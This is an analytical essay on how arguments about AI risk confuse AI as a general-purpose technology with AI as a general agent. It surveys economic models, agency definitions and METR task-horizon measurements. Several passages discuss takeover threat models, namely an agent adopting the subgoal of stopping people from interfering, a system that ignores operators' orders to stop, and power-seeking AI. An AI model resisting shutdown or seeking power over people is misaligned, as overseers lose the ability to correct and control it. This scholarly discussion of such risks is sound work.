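# General-purpose technology and general agency in arguments about AI risk

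## What are the two ideas, and how do they get confused?

In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving, and that raises the return to invention in those sectors. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. A general agent is a system that can choose and carry out multi-step actions towards goals across many kinds of tasks and settings. Most human adults are general agents. A machine can have general agency to a greater or lesser degree, and it does not have to be conscious to have it.

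People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence draw on both ideas, often without saying which one they mean. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) distinguishes them in *AI Governance*. What he calls the "superintelligence perspective" concerns an AI agent whose cognitive abilities vastly exceed any human's, and the worry is that people will lose control of it. The other perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, and the worries are about inequality, cheap surveillance or a disrupted nuclear balance. Dafoe regards the perspectives as compatible and wants researchers to work from both.

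The two ideas are compatible because "general-purpose technology" describes a technology's role in an economy, while "general agent" describes what a single system can do.

### Four cases

Electricity runs lifts, smelters and hospital wards, and it has no goals. It kills people every year without ever trying to.

AI agents at work in many firms have both properties to some degree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system designed to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, with the help of tools such as memory and a computer interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that, unlike earlier generative models, agents can act directly on the systems they connect to.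 It also reports that doubts about reliability and security hold adoption back, so although many firms use agents, agents do not yet do most work.

A capable agent that its developer has not released has agency without diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across a society. The safety report distinguishes internal deployment, a developer's use of its own system inside the company, from deployment to customers. It also mentions an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. Solving set problems is a long way from general agency, but the example shows that a very capable system can exist without customers. If the developer gave such a system tools, a long task and permission to act on the company's own computers, it would be an agent that almost nobody uses. Electricity has no equivalent case, because a dynamo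 did very little until it was connected to something.

The cotton gin, a machine of the 1790s that pulls cotton fibre away from the seed, is neither a general-purpose technology nor a general agent. It does one job in one industry and makes no choices. But it helped make slave-grown cotton profitable across the American South, so a technology can be neither and still do great harm.

A technology can be general-purpose, a general agent, both, or neither, so knowing that it has one of these properties does not settle whether it has the other. The two may still be causally linked, since people have reasons to turn useful machines into agents.

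### Three senses of "general"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "general". When economists call a technology general, they mean that it has many uses across the economy, though each device may be specialised. Electricity is general because many trades use it in many devices, even though the motor in a lathe or a lift does only one thing.

Regulators use "general-purpose" differently, to mean that one model can do many tasks. Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, reprinted on the German Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". As a rule of thumb, according to a recital that the European Commission cites in its guidance, a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its developer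 trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data from the rest. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why this training produces such breadth. To fill in missing words in arbitrary text, a language model has to build an internal representation of the text, which users can then apply to tasks for which nobody trained the model.

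Neither the definition nor the recital mentions goals or the number of firms that use the model. Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" in a similar sense in their safety report. They apply the term to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. AlphaFold 3 is not an agent, and they list agents as one of six types of general-purpose AI, in a list that also includes image and video generators. The legal definition also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so a laboratory's experimental agent can fall outside the category of "general-purpose AI model", however broad its abilities.

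Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually mean one agent that pursues many goals in many settings. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, breaks AGI into three properties: autonomy, meaning independence of action; generality, meaning breadth of scope and adaptability; and intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre gives examples of how a system can have one without the others: it can be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous within a limited scope. On this scheme, autonomy separates a model with many tasks from an agent with many goals. For example, a language model that only responds to questions may be very general but have very little autonomy.

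"AI is general-purpose" might mean that farms, hospitals and accountants will all use AI. It might mean that one model can both translate a contract and debug a program. Or it might mean that one system could run a business this month and a research programme the next. Evidence for any one of these claims is weak evidence for the other two.

### From electricity to slowness, from usefulness to takeover

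The economist Robin Hanson makes the comparison with electricity plainly in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. ("GPT" here means "general-purpose technology".) He argues that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have large, wide effects because firms had to reorganise their processes and build up complementary capital, and that AI will take decades too because it belongs to the same class. He adds that people can see this without following the technical details. Crawford (2024), in *Big tech transitions are slow*, reasons similarly from the electric motor, which transformed factory production only about fifty years after its invention, in part because owners had to redesign whole factories around many small motors.

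This forecast about the economy has historical precedent. Hanson means effects large enough to show up in GDP growth or workforce participation. A reader who concludes from it that nothing dangerous can happen for decades is also assuming that serious harm reaches people only through wide use. A dangerous agent inside one laboratory, if such a thing is possible, would be a counterexample. Hanson does not draw that conclusion. He allows for a small risk from self-improving AI agents and proposes extra legal liability for it.

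Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, state the missing premise explicitly. In their essay on AI as "normal technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they say they see both benefits and risks as arising primarily from deployment rather than development. They also hold that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. Given those two premises, their case for slow and manageable change is coherent, and critics have specific claims to dispute. Someone who borrows only the comparison with electricity leaves out both premises.

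The comparison also doesn't show that AI is safe. Dafoe points to the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. Engines have no intentions, and it is hard to blame these effects on the negligence or malice of any person or group.

The opposite mistake is to infer a risk of takeover from usefulness alone. In the summary that opens the essay, Aguirre moves within a single sentence from AI as a faster and cheaper alternative to people in the economy to AI "eventually in control of our civilization". Low cost explains why firms would buy AI, but not why it would end up in charge. Spreadsheets, for example, were cheaper than clerks, and people did not lose control to them. Aguirre supplies the missing steps later, with arguments about high autonomy and a superhuman system's incentive to improve itself. The conclusion depends on these arguments,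 so a reader who remembers only the economics is missing the reasons for it.

Seth Herd made a serious argument connecting usefulness with agency in the 2023 forum post *AGI isn't just a technology*. Herd argues that people will keep turning AI tools into agents because they want systems that get things done, and that the ability to set subgoals helps with hard problems in any case. Herd treats agency as a spectrum that includes a saw, a chess program, a language model and a human being. A system at the far end pursues goals and picks its own subgoals, one of which might be to stop people from interfering. Sceptics replied under the post that language models had shown surprisingly little agency for their apparent intelligence, because they react to a stimulus and then stop.

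Events since then have supported Herd's commercial point. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe growth in deployment, which is what one would expect if developers move towards agents because they are useful. This growth does not resolve the sceptics' deeper doubt about whether these systems have any drive to change the world to their own liking. Besides agency, a takeover would require goals or subgoals that conflict with what people want, and the means to prevail.

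### Byrnes's objection to the economists

Dafoe remarked in 2020 that most economists and policy analysts are closest to the general-purpose-technology view. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks their training is partly to blame. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the words "labour" and "capital" mark a superficial difference, whether or not a human does the work, but also carry unspoken assumptions. Capital is typically something like an injection-moulding machine, which does nothing until somebody runs it. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that could do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as found companies, carry out research and learn new skills. Economists who class that package as capital also assume, without examining the assumption, that someone else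 directs it. They then overlook questions that a person with no economics training would ask straight away, such as what the machines would want and who would hold the hard power. Byrnes adds that economics courses dwell on the gains from trade, whereas a strong enough party may do better by taking what it wants.

A related post by Byrnes, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, presents a puzzle about whether to treat AGI as labour or as a product. Economists have good historical evidence that when a population grows, people find new productive things to do, so labour keeps its value in the long run. They also have good evidence that when demand for a product grows, producers gain experience and the product gets cheaper. AGI's price should therefore hold up if it is labour but fall towards the cost of making it if it is a product, so the choice of label can reverse the forecast.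 A system that was both would stay valuable while becoming ever cheaper to produce, and Byrnes concludes that its market could never settle. That conclusion is open to challenge, because in ordinary growth theory a market can clear at every moment while supply and demand both keep growing, and shortages of chips or power might slow the process down.

The 2026 post *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* extends the complaint to the assumptions of standard economic models, which trace all consumption back to human wants and take enforceable property rights as given. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending would presumably count as consumption, but the models don't account for it. One economist agreed in the comments, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so publishable papers make small changes to established models. Another reader asked which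 published conclusions would fail if the models included AI consumers, since forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share seem to hold either way. The author named two papers in reply but left the detailed analysis to others.

The economists' main defence is that they haven't overlooked the idea of AI as an agent, and may leave machine coups out of a model because they don't expect machines to have the abilities or dispositions to stage one. Some published work supports this. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, and derives the consequences, including wages that converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. In a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, an economist builds the analysis on the usual capital and labour, but lists AI risk and alignment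 (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as a separate theme, while admitting to having little to say about it. Some economic writing now deals with agents directly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, quotes recommendations from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, including investment in tools that condense the behaviour of AI agents into signals that human experts can check.

Byrnes criticises economists who have never considered that real AGI could change everything, or whose forecasts assume, without saying so, that AI methods will stay roughly as they are. Byrnes doesn't object to economists who think real AGI would change everything but isn't coming soon. The evidence that this oversight is widespread is thin, mostly social-media posts and conversations, and Byrnes grants that plenty of people outside economics share it. Even so, the economists' defence answers only part of the criticism.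 Restrepo grants that machines could do every job but still analyses them as computing power, an input to production. An economist can accept the most extreme forecast of capability and still leave out agency, because the premise that machines can do all the work is separate from the premise that they act on their own account.

### The premise-removal test

One way to tell such premises apart is to remove one from an argument and check whether the conclusion still follows. Dafoe's list, for example, includes the worry that AI will reduce the share of income that goes to labour. Someone might argue for this from three premises: AI does many jobs more cheaply than people, employers in most sectors adopt it, and AI systems pursue goals of their own. This argument depends on diffusion but not on agency. The conclusion still follows without the premise about goals, because a machine can do a job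 more cheaply than a person without having goals. Without the premise about adoption, the argument supports only a prediction that a few occupations will lose income.

The test shows what an argument depends on, but not whether its premises are true. Applying it takes some judgement, because removing a premise may weaken an argument without defeating it, and a defender can sometimes substitute another premise.

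## What makes a technology general-purpose, and does AI qualify?

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its standard meaning in a 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* They wanted to explain why a few technologies, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, seem to have driven eras of economic growth. The three-part definition given earlier comes from their criteria of pervasiveness, technical improvement and "innovational complementarities". The last means that improvements in the core technology make invention more productive in the sectors that use it.

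Innovational complementarities distinguish a general-purpose technology from a product that merely sells well everywhere. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) gives the example of cheap microchips, which made the video-game industry possible. That industry then spurred the development of graphics processors, which engineers now use for work unrelated to games, including training neural networks.

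### Why both sides invest too little and too late

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model an economy in which one sector makes the core technology and several application sectors use it. The quality of the core technology, such as the speed of a chip, is z. Each application sector also does some inventing of its own, such as designing new machines around the chip, and T is the amount it does. The sector earns Π(z, T) and pays C(T) for the inventing, so it chooses the T that maximizes Π(z, T) − C(T).

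The complementarity assumption is that one more unit of T adds more to earnings, Π, when z is high than when z is low. Investment in either T or z therefore raises the return on investment in the other. For example, a faster chip gives a maker of hospital scanners a reason to design a better scanner. Better scanners make a fast chip more valuable, so the chipmaker has a reason to improve the chip again.

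The chipmaker and the scanner makers each collect only part of the gain from their own investments. The chipmaker can't charge scanner makers everything that a faster chip is worth to them, and part of the value of a new scanner goes to the chipmaker as extra sales. Each side therefore stops investing when its own gain no longer covers its cost, even if the joint gain still would. The application sectors also benefit from one another's demand. If demand from truck makers leads the chipmaker to build a faster chip, scanner makers can use it too.

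A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a chipmaker sells to two application sectors, scanners and trucks. The chipmaker can develop a better chip for $10 million, and each sector can redesign its product for $4 million. Neither improvement adds anything without the other. A sector that puts the new chip in a redesigned product gains $12 million, and the chip is priced so that the sector and the chipmaker split this gain evenly.

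If all three invest, they spend $18 million and earn $24 million, leaving each $2 million ahead. But no firm wants to invest first, because the chipmaker would lose $10 million by investing alone and a scanner maker would lose $4 million. Even if one scanner maker also invested, the chipmaker would earn only $6 million and still make a loss. It is therefore stable for all three to invest or for none to, and which happens depends on what each firm expects the others to do. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) point out in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* that the feedback in such a game can produce a virtuous circle or a vicious one.

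If the chip instead costs $14 million, the project is still worth doing, since its $24 million return exceeds the total cost of $22 million. But the chipmaker's share is only $12 million, so the chipmaker won't go ahead even if it is certain that both application sectors will follow. A third application sector with the same numbers would raise the chipmaker's share to $18 million, making the project worthwhile for the chipmaker and allowing every sector to benefit.

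Delay makes the problem worse. If the application sectors need a year to redesign their products after the $10 million chip appears, the chipmaker has to wait a year for its $12 million. At a required annual return of 25 per cent, that is worth $9.6 million today, which is less than the chip costs. The chipmaker and its customers therefore each wait for the other to move first. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the resulting innovation "too little, too late". Klinger and colleagues add that rapid change in the core technology makes its path hard to predict, which gives everyone another reason to wait.

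### Competing criteria

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar have worked on a longer list of characteristics since the 1990s. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, they defend the current list of six against critics. On their account, a general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers do with the chips they help to design. It makes many later inventions possible, and some of these transform the economy, and often politics and society as well. It has many applications and no close substitutes. It also starts out crude and becomes more complex, acquiring the other characteristics gradually. The electronic computer, for example, clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but exactly when is debatable.

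Bekar and colleagues also distinguish between having many uses and being widely used. Electricity has many uses, while the railway has a single generic use, transport, but most of the economy relied on it. They count both kinds as general-purpose technologies, so their class includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Other scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution.

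Definitions differ mainly on whether a general-purpose technology must affect the whole economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, require it to be "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave such effects out of their definition, because including an effect makes it impossible to ask whether it always occurs. Their example is the laser. Shops, hospitals and observatories use lasers, which have made many new things possible, but lasers never disrupted the economy, because they fitted into existing structures.

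Robin Hanson expects AI to take decades partly because it belongs to the same class as steam and electricity. On the six-part definition, that class also includes the laser, which required less reorganisation than electricity, so membership doesn't imply a long delay. Bekar and colleagues find that a slump followed by a surge in growth was inevitable only in the early mathematical models that came after Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's. They also find that those models relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time, and that everybody recognises it on arrival and foresees its lifetime value. Hanson therefore also needs the premise, which he argues for, that AI resembles electricity rather than the laser in how much reorganisation it requires.

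### Is the concept too loose?

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks that the category of general-purpose technology obscures more than it clarifies. In criticisms from 2011 that Bekar and colleagues quote, Field observes that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can greatly affect productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but hardly matters. Field also doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to justify grouping them, and complains that theorists misidentify the important inventions. For example, they celebrate the dynamo, but Field credits the steam turbine with making commercial electric power possible.

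Bekar and colleagues have a good answer about the pen, which fails their test because it has many close substitutes. They accept the point about the cotton gin, because nothing in the theory prevents technologies that are not general-purpose from having effects just as large. On the dynamo, they reply that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge that no single machine embodies, in this case knowledge of how to generate and distribute electricity. They admit that the boundary of the category is fuzzy but say the same of "monopoly" and "oligopoly", which economists still find useful.

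Bekar and colleagues have more trouble with testing. A historian can show that a technology is general-purpose by documenting all six characteristics, but failing to find them does not show that it isn't, since further research might turn them up. They acknowledge this, and borrow Karl Popper's comparison with the claim that angels exist. They can rule out the felt-tipped pen only because its uses are few enough to list. Nobody can list all of AI's uses, so Field's complaint still partly holds in the cases that people argue about.

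Statistical tests haven't helped much. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to check whether electricity was a general-purpose technology, reasoning that later patents from many industries should cite a truly general invention. Electricity patents had lower generality scores than others, such as those for chemicals, and fewer citations per patent. Bekar and colleagues respond that the inventors of washing machines and radios had no reason to cite electricity, that firms left much of their redesign of factories around electric motors unpatented, and that the data left out computers and communications. Most people would sooner reject the test than conclude that electricity wasn't a general-purpose technology, which is a reason for caution about patent evidence on AI, whether or not it suggests that AI qualifies.

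### AI as a large technical system

Vannuccini and Prytkova accept the concept of a general-purpose technology but deny that AI is one. They call AI a "large technical system", a term for infrastructure, such as a telephone network, that has many interlocking parts and that many organisations keep running. On their account, AI consists of algorithms, computing power, data and the setting in which a system works, and different users need different things from these parts. Makers of self-driving cars want accurate algorithms and chips that use little energy. Drug companies want access to medical records and algorithms they can explain. On this view, AI has no single core technology whose quality could be the z in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

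They also found that AI adoption was limited. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of American job advertisements in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.1 per cent in construction. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 per cent of firms reported testing or using any given AI technology, such as machine learning or voice recognition. In Bekar and colleagues' terms, AI had many uses but was not widely used. It also had substitutes, since firms could analyse their business or screen job applicants without it. Vannuccini and Prytkova judged that the economy would not collapse if AI disappeared.

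Defenders of the label can reply, with good reason, that a technology can be both general-purpose and a large technical system. The definitions in Bekar and colleagues allow for a "closely related group of technologies", and electricity, the standard example, needed generators, transformers and transmission lines. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of a large technical system largely from the history of electric power. Having several core sectors also makes the coordination problem harder. If the chip, the algorithm and the data come from three different suppliers, more parties have to act before anyone profits.

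Vannuccini and Prytkova's point about shallow use was sound when they made it, and they called the general-purpose label premature only "for now". But their description of a neural network as tied to the task it performs is out of date. As Dhar (2023) explains in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, developers used to train a model to predict pneumonia from one hospital's cases, and it might not work at the hospital down the road. A pre-trained language model can summarise a legal document or explain a joke without special training in either. Dhar concludes that AI has turned from an application into a general-purpose technology, which infers a role in the economy from the breadth of one model. Breadth makes it cheaper for many sectors to adopt the same model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

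### Testing AI against each criterion

How pervasive AI appears depends largely on what it is compared with. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) compared emerging technologies using online job postings and found that a cluster of machine learning and related data-science technologies was relatively likely to be general-purpose. Vannuccini and Prytkova drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data because they measured AI's share of all jobs. Both findings can be right, since a technology can be more common than other emerging technologies and still be rare. Job postings also become a worse guide as a technology matures, because employers don't usually mention ordinary tools. An employer advertises for machine-learning engineers, but doesn't usually mention that a new bookkeeper will use a chatbot.

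Another measure is task exposure, which is how much of people's work a technology could speed up. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, used human annotators and the model GPT-4 to judge whether a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time a work task takes. It estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed in this way, and that about 19 per cent had at least half. This was an early sign that language models had potential uses in nearly every occupation. However, the estimate applied to the models of early 2023 and measured their potential rather than actual use.

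In a more recent study of actual use, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as high and growing, but find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Together, these findings suggest that AI meets the criterion in scope, since it has uses almost everywhere, but is still moving towards meeting it in scale.

It is much easier to show that AI is improving technically. Vannuccini and Prytkova thought in 2021 that people overestimated AI's progress, which came in bursts and depended on joint advances in chips, data and algorithms. This may explain how AI improves, but it doesn't show that AI isn't improving. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. They also cite measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that new models can complete steadily longer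 software tasks.

Researchers first looked for evidence of innovational complementarities in patents and papers. In *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021) searched for inventions whose titles or abstracts mentioned an AI technique. They found 42,971 first patent filings between 1974 and 2018, more than half of them from the last four years of that period. This shows that people were inventing a lot of AI, but not how much AI helped them invent other things. The search would also miss any invention made with AI whose patent doesn't mention it. Leusin and colleagues warn that AI's reach is particularly hard to measure because engineers can embed it in almost any other technology.

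Klinger and colleagues came closer to testing the criterion by tracking deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, across about 134,000 research papers. They report that it grew rapidly, spread into new fields and had an impact there. The papers came from computer science and machine-learning statistics, so this is evidence of spread within computing research and does not cover industries such as farming and construction.

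By 2026 there were more direct examples. Carollo and colleagues point to a burst of invention in products around AI, including coding assistants, search tools and chips. They say AI also appears to be speeding up research in general, citing AlphaFold's use in protein research, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and coding tools that accelerate AI research itself. A tool that helps people discover things also fits a second category, inventions that improve the method of invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the microscope as an example of this category. It distinguishes the microscope from the dynamo, a general-purpose technology, and from the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. Vannuccini and Prytkova had already put AI closer to the microscope, because it takes part in the search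 for new ideas instead of just making the search more rewarding.

Carollo and colleagues, Federal Reserve staff economists writing in their own names, conclude that AI "appears to have all three characteristics" of a general-purpose technology. They base this on Baily and colleagues. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* reaches much the same conclusion. This seems right on Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria, subject to the qualification about how heavily firms use AI.

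Whether AI qualifies is less settled under stricter definitions. Carollo and colleagues also describe general-purpose technologies as adding significantly to productivity growth for many years, which is close to the requirement in Jovanovic and Rousseau. But they find that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, which makes it still a candidate under that definition. It is also doubtful whether AI meets the requirement of having no close substitutes. Bekar and colleagues test electricity against this requirement by imagining that electricity vanished and everyone had to use the next best alternative. If AI vanished, most offices would go back to slower ways of doing the same work, but some research would stop.

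### What the criteria leave out

None of these definitions mentions goals, autonomy or control. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, firms make all the decisions and the technology appears only as z, its level of quality. This is a reasonable way to model a chip. But the equations would be the same if z measured the quality of an AI system that could make its own plans, and they would not represent whose plans the system was following.

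The criteria for a general-purpose technology don't include or imply autonomy, though economists can discuss it separately. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), another OECD paper, examines AI's "unique capacity for autonomy and self-improvement" as well as its potential as a general-purpose technology. The three-masted ship has all six of the characteristics that Bekar and colleagues require, even though its crew controlled where it went. Two AI systems with the same uses, rate of improvement and effect on invention would meet every list of criteria equally well, even if one stopped when its operators told it to and the other did not.

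## What makes a system a general agent, and do today's AI systems qualify?

Agency needs its own criteria, and researchers have not agreed on them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic products, notes that "AI agent" still has no widely accepted definition, despite debate going back to the cybernetics of the 1940s. Of the main accounts, one considers only a system's results, another considers how it chooses its actions, and others grade how much it can do without a person stepping in.

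### Success across all possible environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots alike, so it could not rely on any particular senses, body or language. They borrowed a method from animal research. Nobody can explain a task to a rat, so experimenters give it food when it does the right thing. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an environment likewise sends the agent observations and rewards, the agent sends back actions, and its aim is always to collect reward. An agent's score is

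Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent, π, is any rule that determines the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, might be a maze or a card game, and E contains every environment that has a total reward of at most 1 and that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so more complicated environments have a larger K. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum.

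Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs were 3 and 6 bits long, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/64. A specialist that collects the full reward in the simpler environment and nothing in the other scores 0.125. A generalist that collects 0.9 in both scores about 0.127 and wins. If the more complex environment's program were one bit longer, the generalist would score about 0.120 and lose. This sensitivity is awkward because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and the theory doesn't single out one language as correct.

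Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification. A hospital is a complicated environment, but that doesn't make failure there matter less. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is also hard to build a practical test, because a computer can approach the true score only in the limit.

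The formula also takes each agent's goal as given. It measures how well a system pursues the rewards it receives, but not which goals the system would pursue elsewhere or whether anyone could stop it.

### Planning with a picture of power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes a system as capable of agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The system has strategic awareness if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. "Awareness" here doesn't imply consciousness.

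A chess program plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world contains only a board. A language model may be able to explain how coups succeed but never use that knowledge in a plan. Carlsmith's definition requires planning and strategic awareness in the same process, because his argument that some systems would seek power depends on that combination. The drawback is that an observer can't tell from a test score whether a system has either property. Two systems might write the same code, one by planning and the other by recalling something similar from training.

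### Agency by degrees

Alan Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
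- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and derive four dimensions of their own. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is how much the system can affect its environment, goal complexity is how elaborate its aims and subgoals can be, and generality is the range of tasks and settings it can handle. They don't require an agent to have beliefs or desires like a person's. They want a system's level on each dimension to help regulators decide how to oversee it, since a program that follows a fixed workflow needs less checking than one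 that decides its own steps.

The rough scores below apply both lists to three ordinary systems: a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off, a chatbot that only replies in text, and a coding agent that receives a bug report and can edit files and run programs. A different thermostat or chatbot could score differently.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Very low | High | High |
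| Directness of impact | High | Low | High |
| Goal-directedness | High | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Long-term planning | None | Low | Medium to high |
| Autonomy | Low | Low | Medium to high |
| Efficacy | Low | Low | Medium |
| Goal complexity | Very low | Medium | High |
| Generality | Very low | High | Medium to high |

The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on directness and goal-directedness. It switches the boiler without anyone approving each change, and everything it does serves one measurable objective. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, though, because a system with a single fixed rule is harmless in most houses, however directly it acts. A general agent also needs breadth and planning.

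A chatbot and a coding agent may run on the same underlying model. They differ mostly in the surrounding software, which researchers call a scaffold. The scaffold supplies memory and tools, and it feeds the result of each action back to the model. A developer can therefore increase a system's agency considerably without training a new model, and a regulator who examines only the model will miss the change.

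### Can general capability come without general agency?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that a collection of AI systems could do any task people want done without any of the systems having a goal beyond its own job. He calls this collection comprehensive AI services. He starts from the observation that AI development is itself a set of tasks, such as collecting data and designing, training and testing a model. Developers can automate each task with a system that has a limited job, a limited budget and a definite product to deliver. Once they have automated enough of these tasks, people can order new AI systems as a service, so the collection could cover new tasks too.

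Drexler accepts that somebody could build a single agent to run an entire bridge design project, but argues that the project wouldn't need one. One service could propose designs, another could simulate them in high winds and a third could estimate costs, while engineers choose between the results. Each service might far surpass any human at its task.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had argued against a similar idea in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. That idea, "tool AI", was to confine AI to giving information and leave every action to people. Branwen's economic argument is that a human who has to approve each step is slow and expensive, so users and markets reward systems that act. For example, a program that only advises on trades will lose to one that makes them. Branwen also argues that acting improves thinking, because a system that chooses which data to examine,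 which experiment to run, and how long to work on a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it receives.

Branwen's argument is stronger against tool AI than against Drexler's proposal, which allows AI services to act as long as they stay within a job. To apply to Drexler's proposal, the argument must also assume that customers would rather give a whole project to one system than manage the hand-offs between ten. That seems plausible, since coordinating services is work too, and a system that coordinated them for every kind of project would be close to a general agent.

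Branwen's argument, like Herd's about useful tools, links general-purpose technology to general agency. When a technology has customers in every sector, and they pay more for systems that finish jobs, developers have a reason to build agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect early signs of this. Salesforce set a goal of deploying a billion agents by the end of 2025, Microsoft added autonomous agents to its Copilot Studio, and Anthropic enabled Claude 3.5 to move a cursor and click. These products and goals don't measure use, but they are what Branwen's argument predicts. The market rewarded caution less. *The AI Agent Index* found that 19.4 per cent of the systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than a tenth reported an external safety evaluation.

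Drexler was partly right. Companies mostly run agents on limited jobs with a budget and an end, and many agents delegate parts of their work to subagents. But a few very general models do most of these jobs, whereas Drexler expected many specialized systems. Longer jobs are also worth more to customers, which gives developers a reason to keep raising these limits.

Customers who pay for a finished project want an agent that plans, persists and uses tools, but they have no use for one with lasting goals of its own. If such goals appeared, they would have to come from something other than demand, such as a flaw in training.

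### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures one part of general agency, the ability to carry a long task through to the end. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

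P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, a pace that would multiply it by eight in a year. METR has now added tasks that would take people far longer, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

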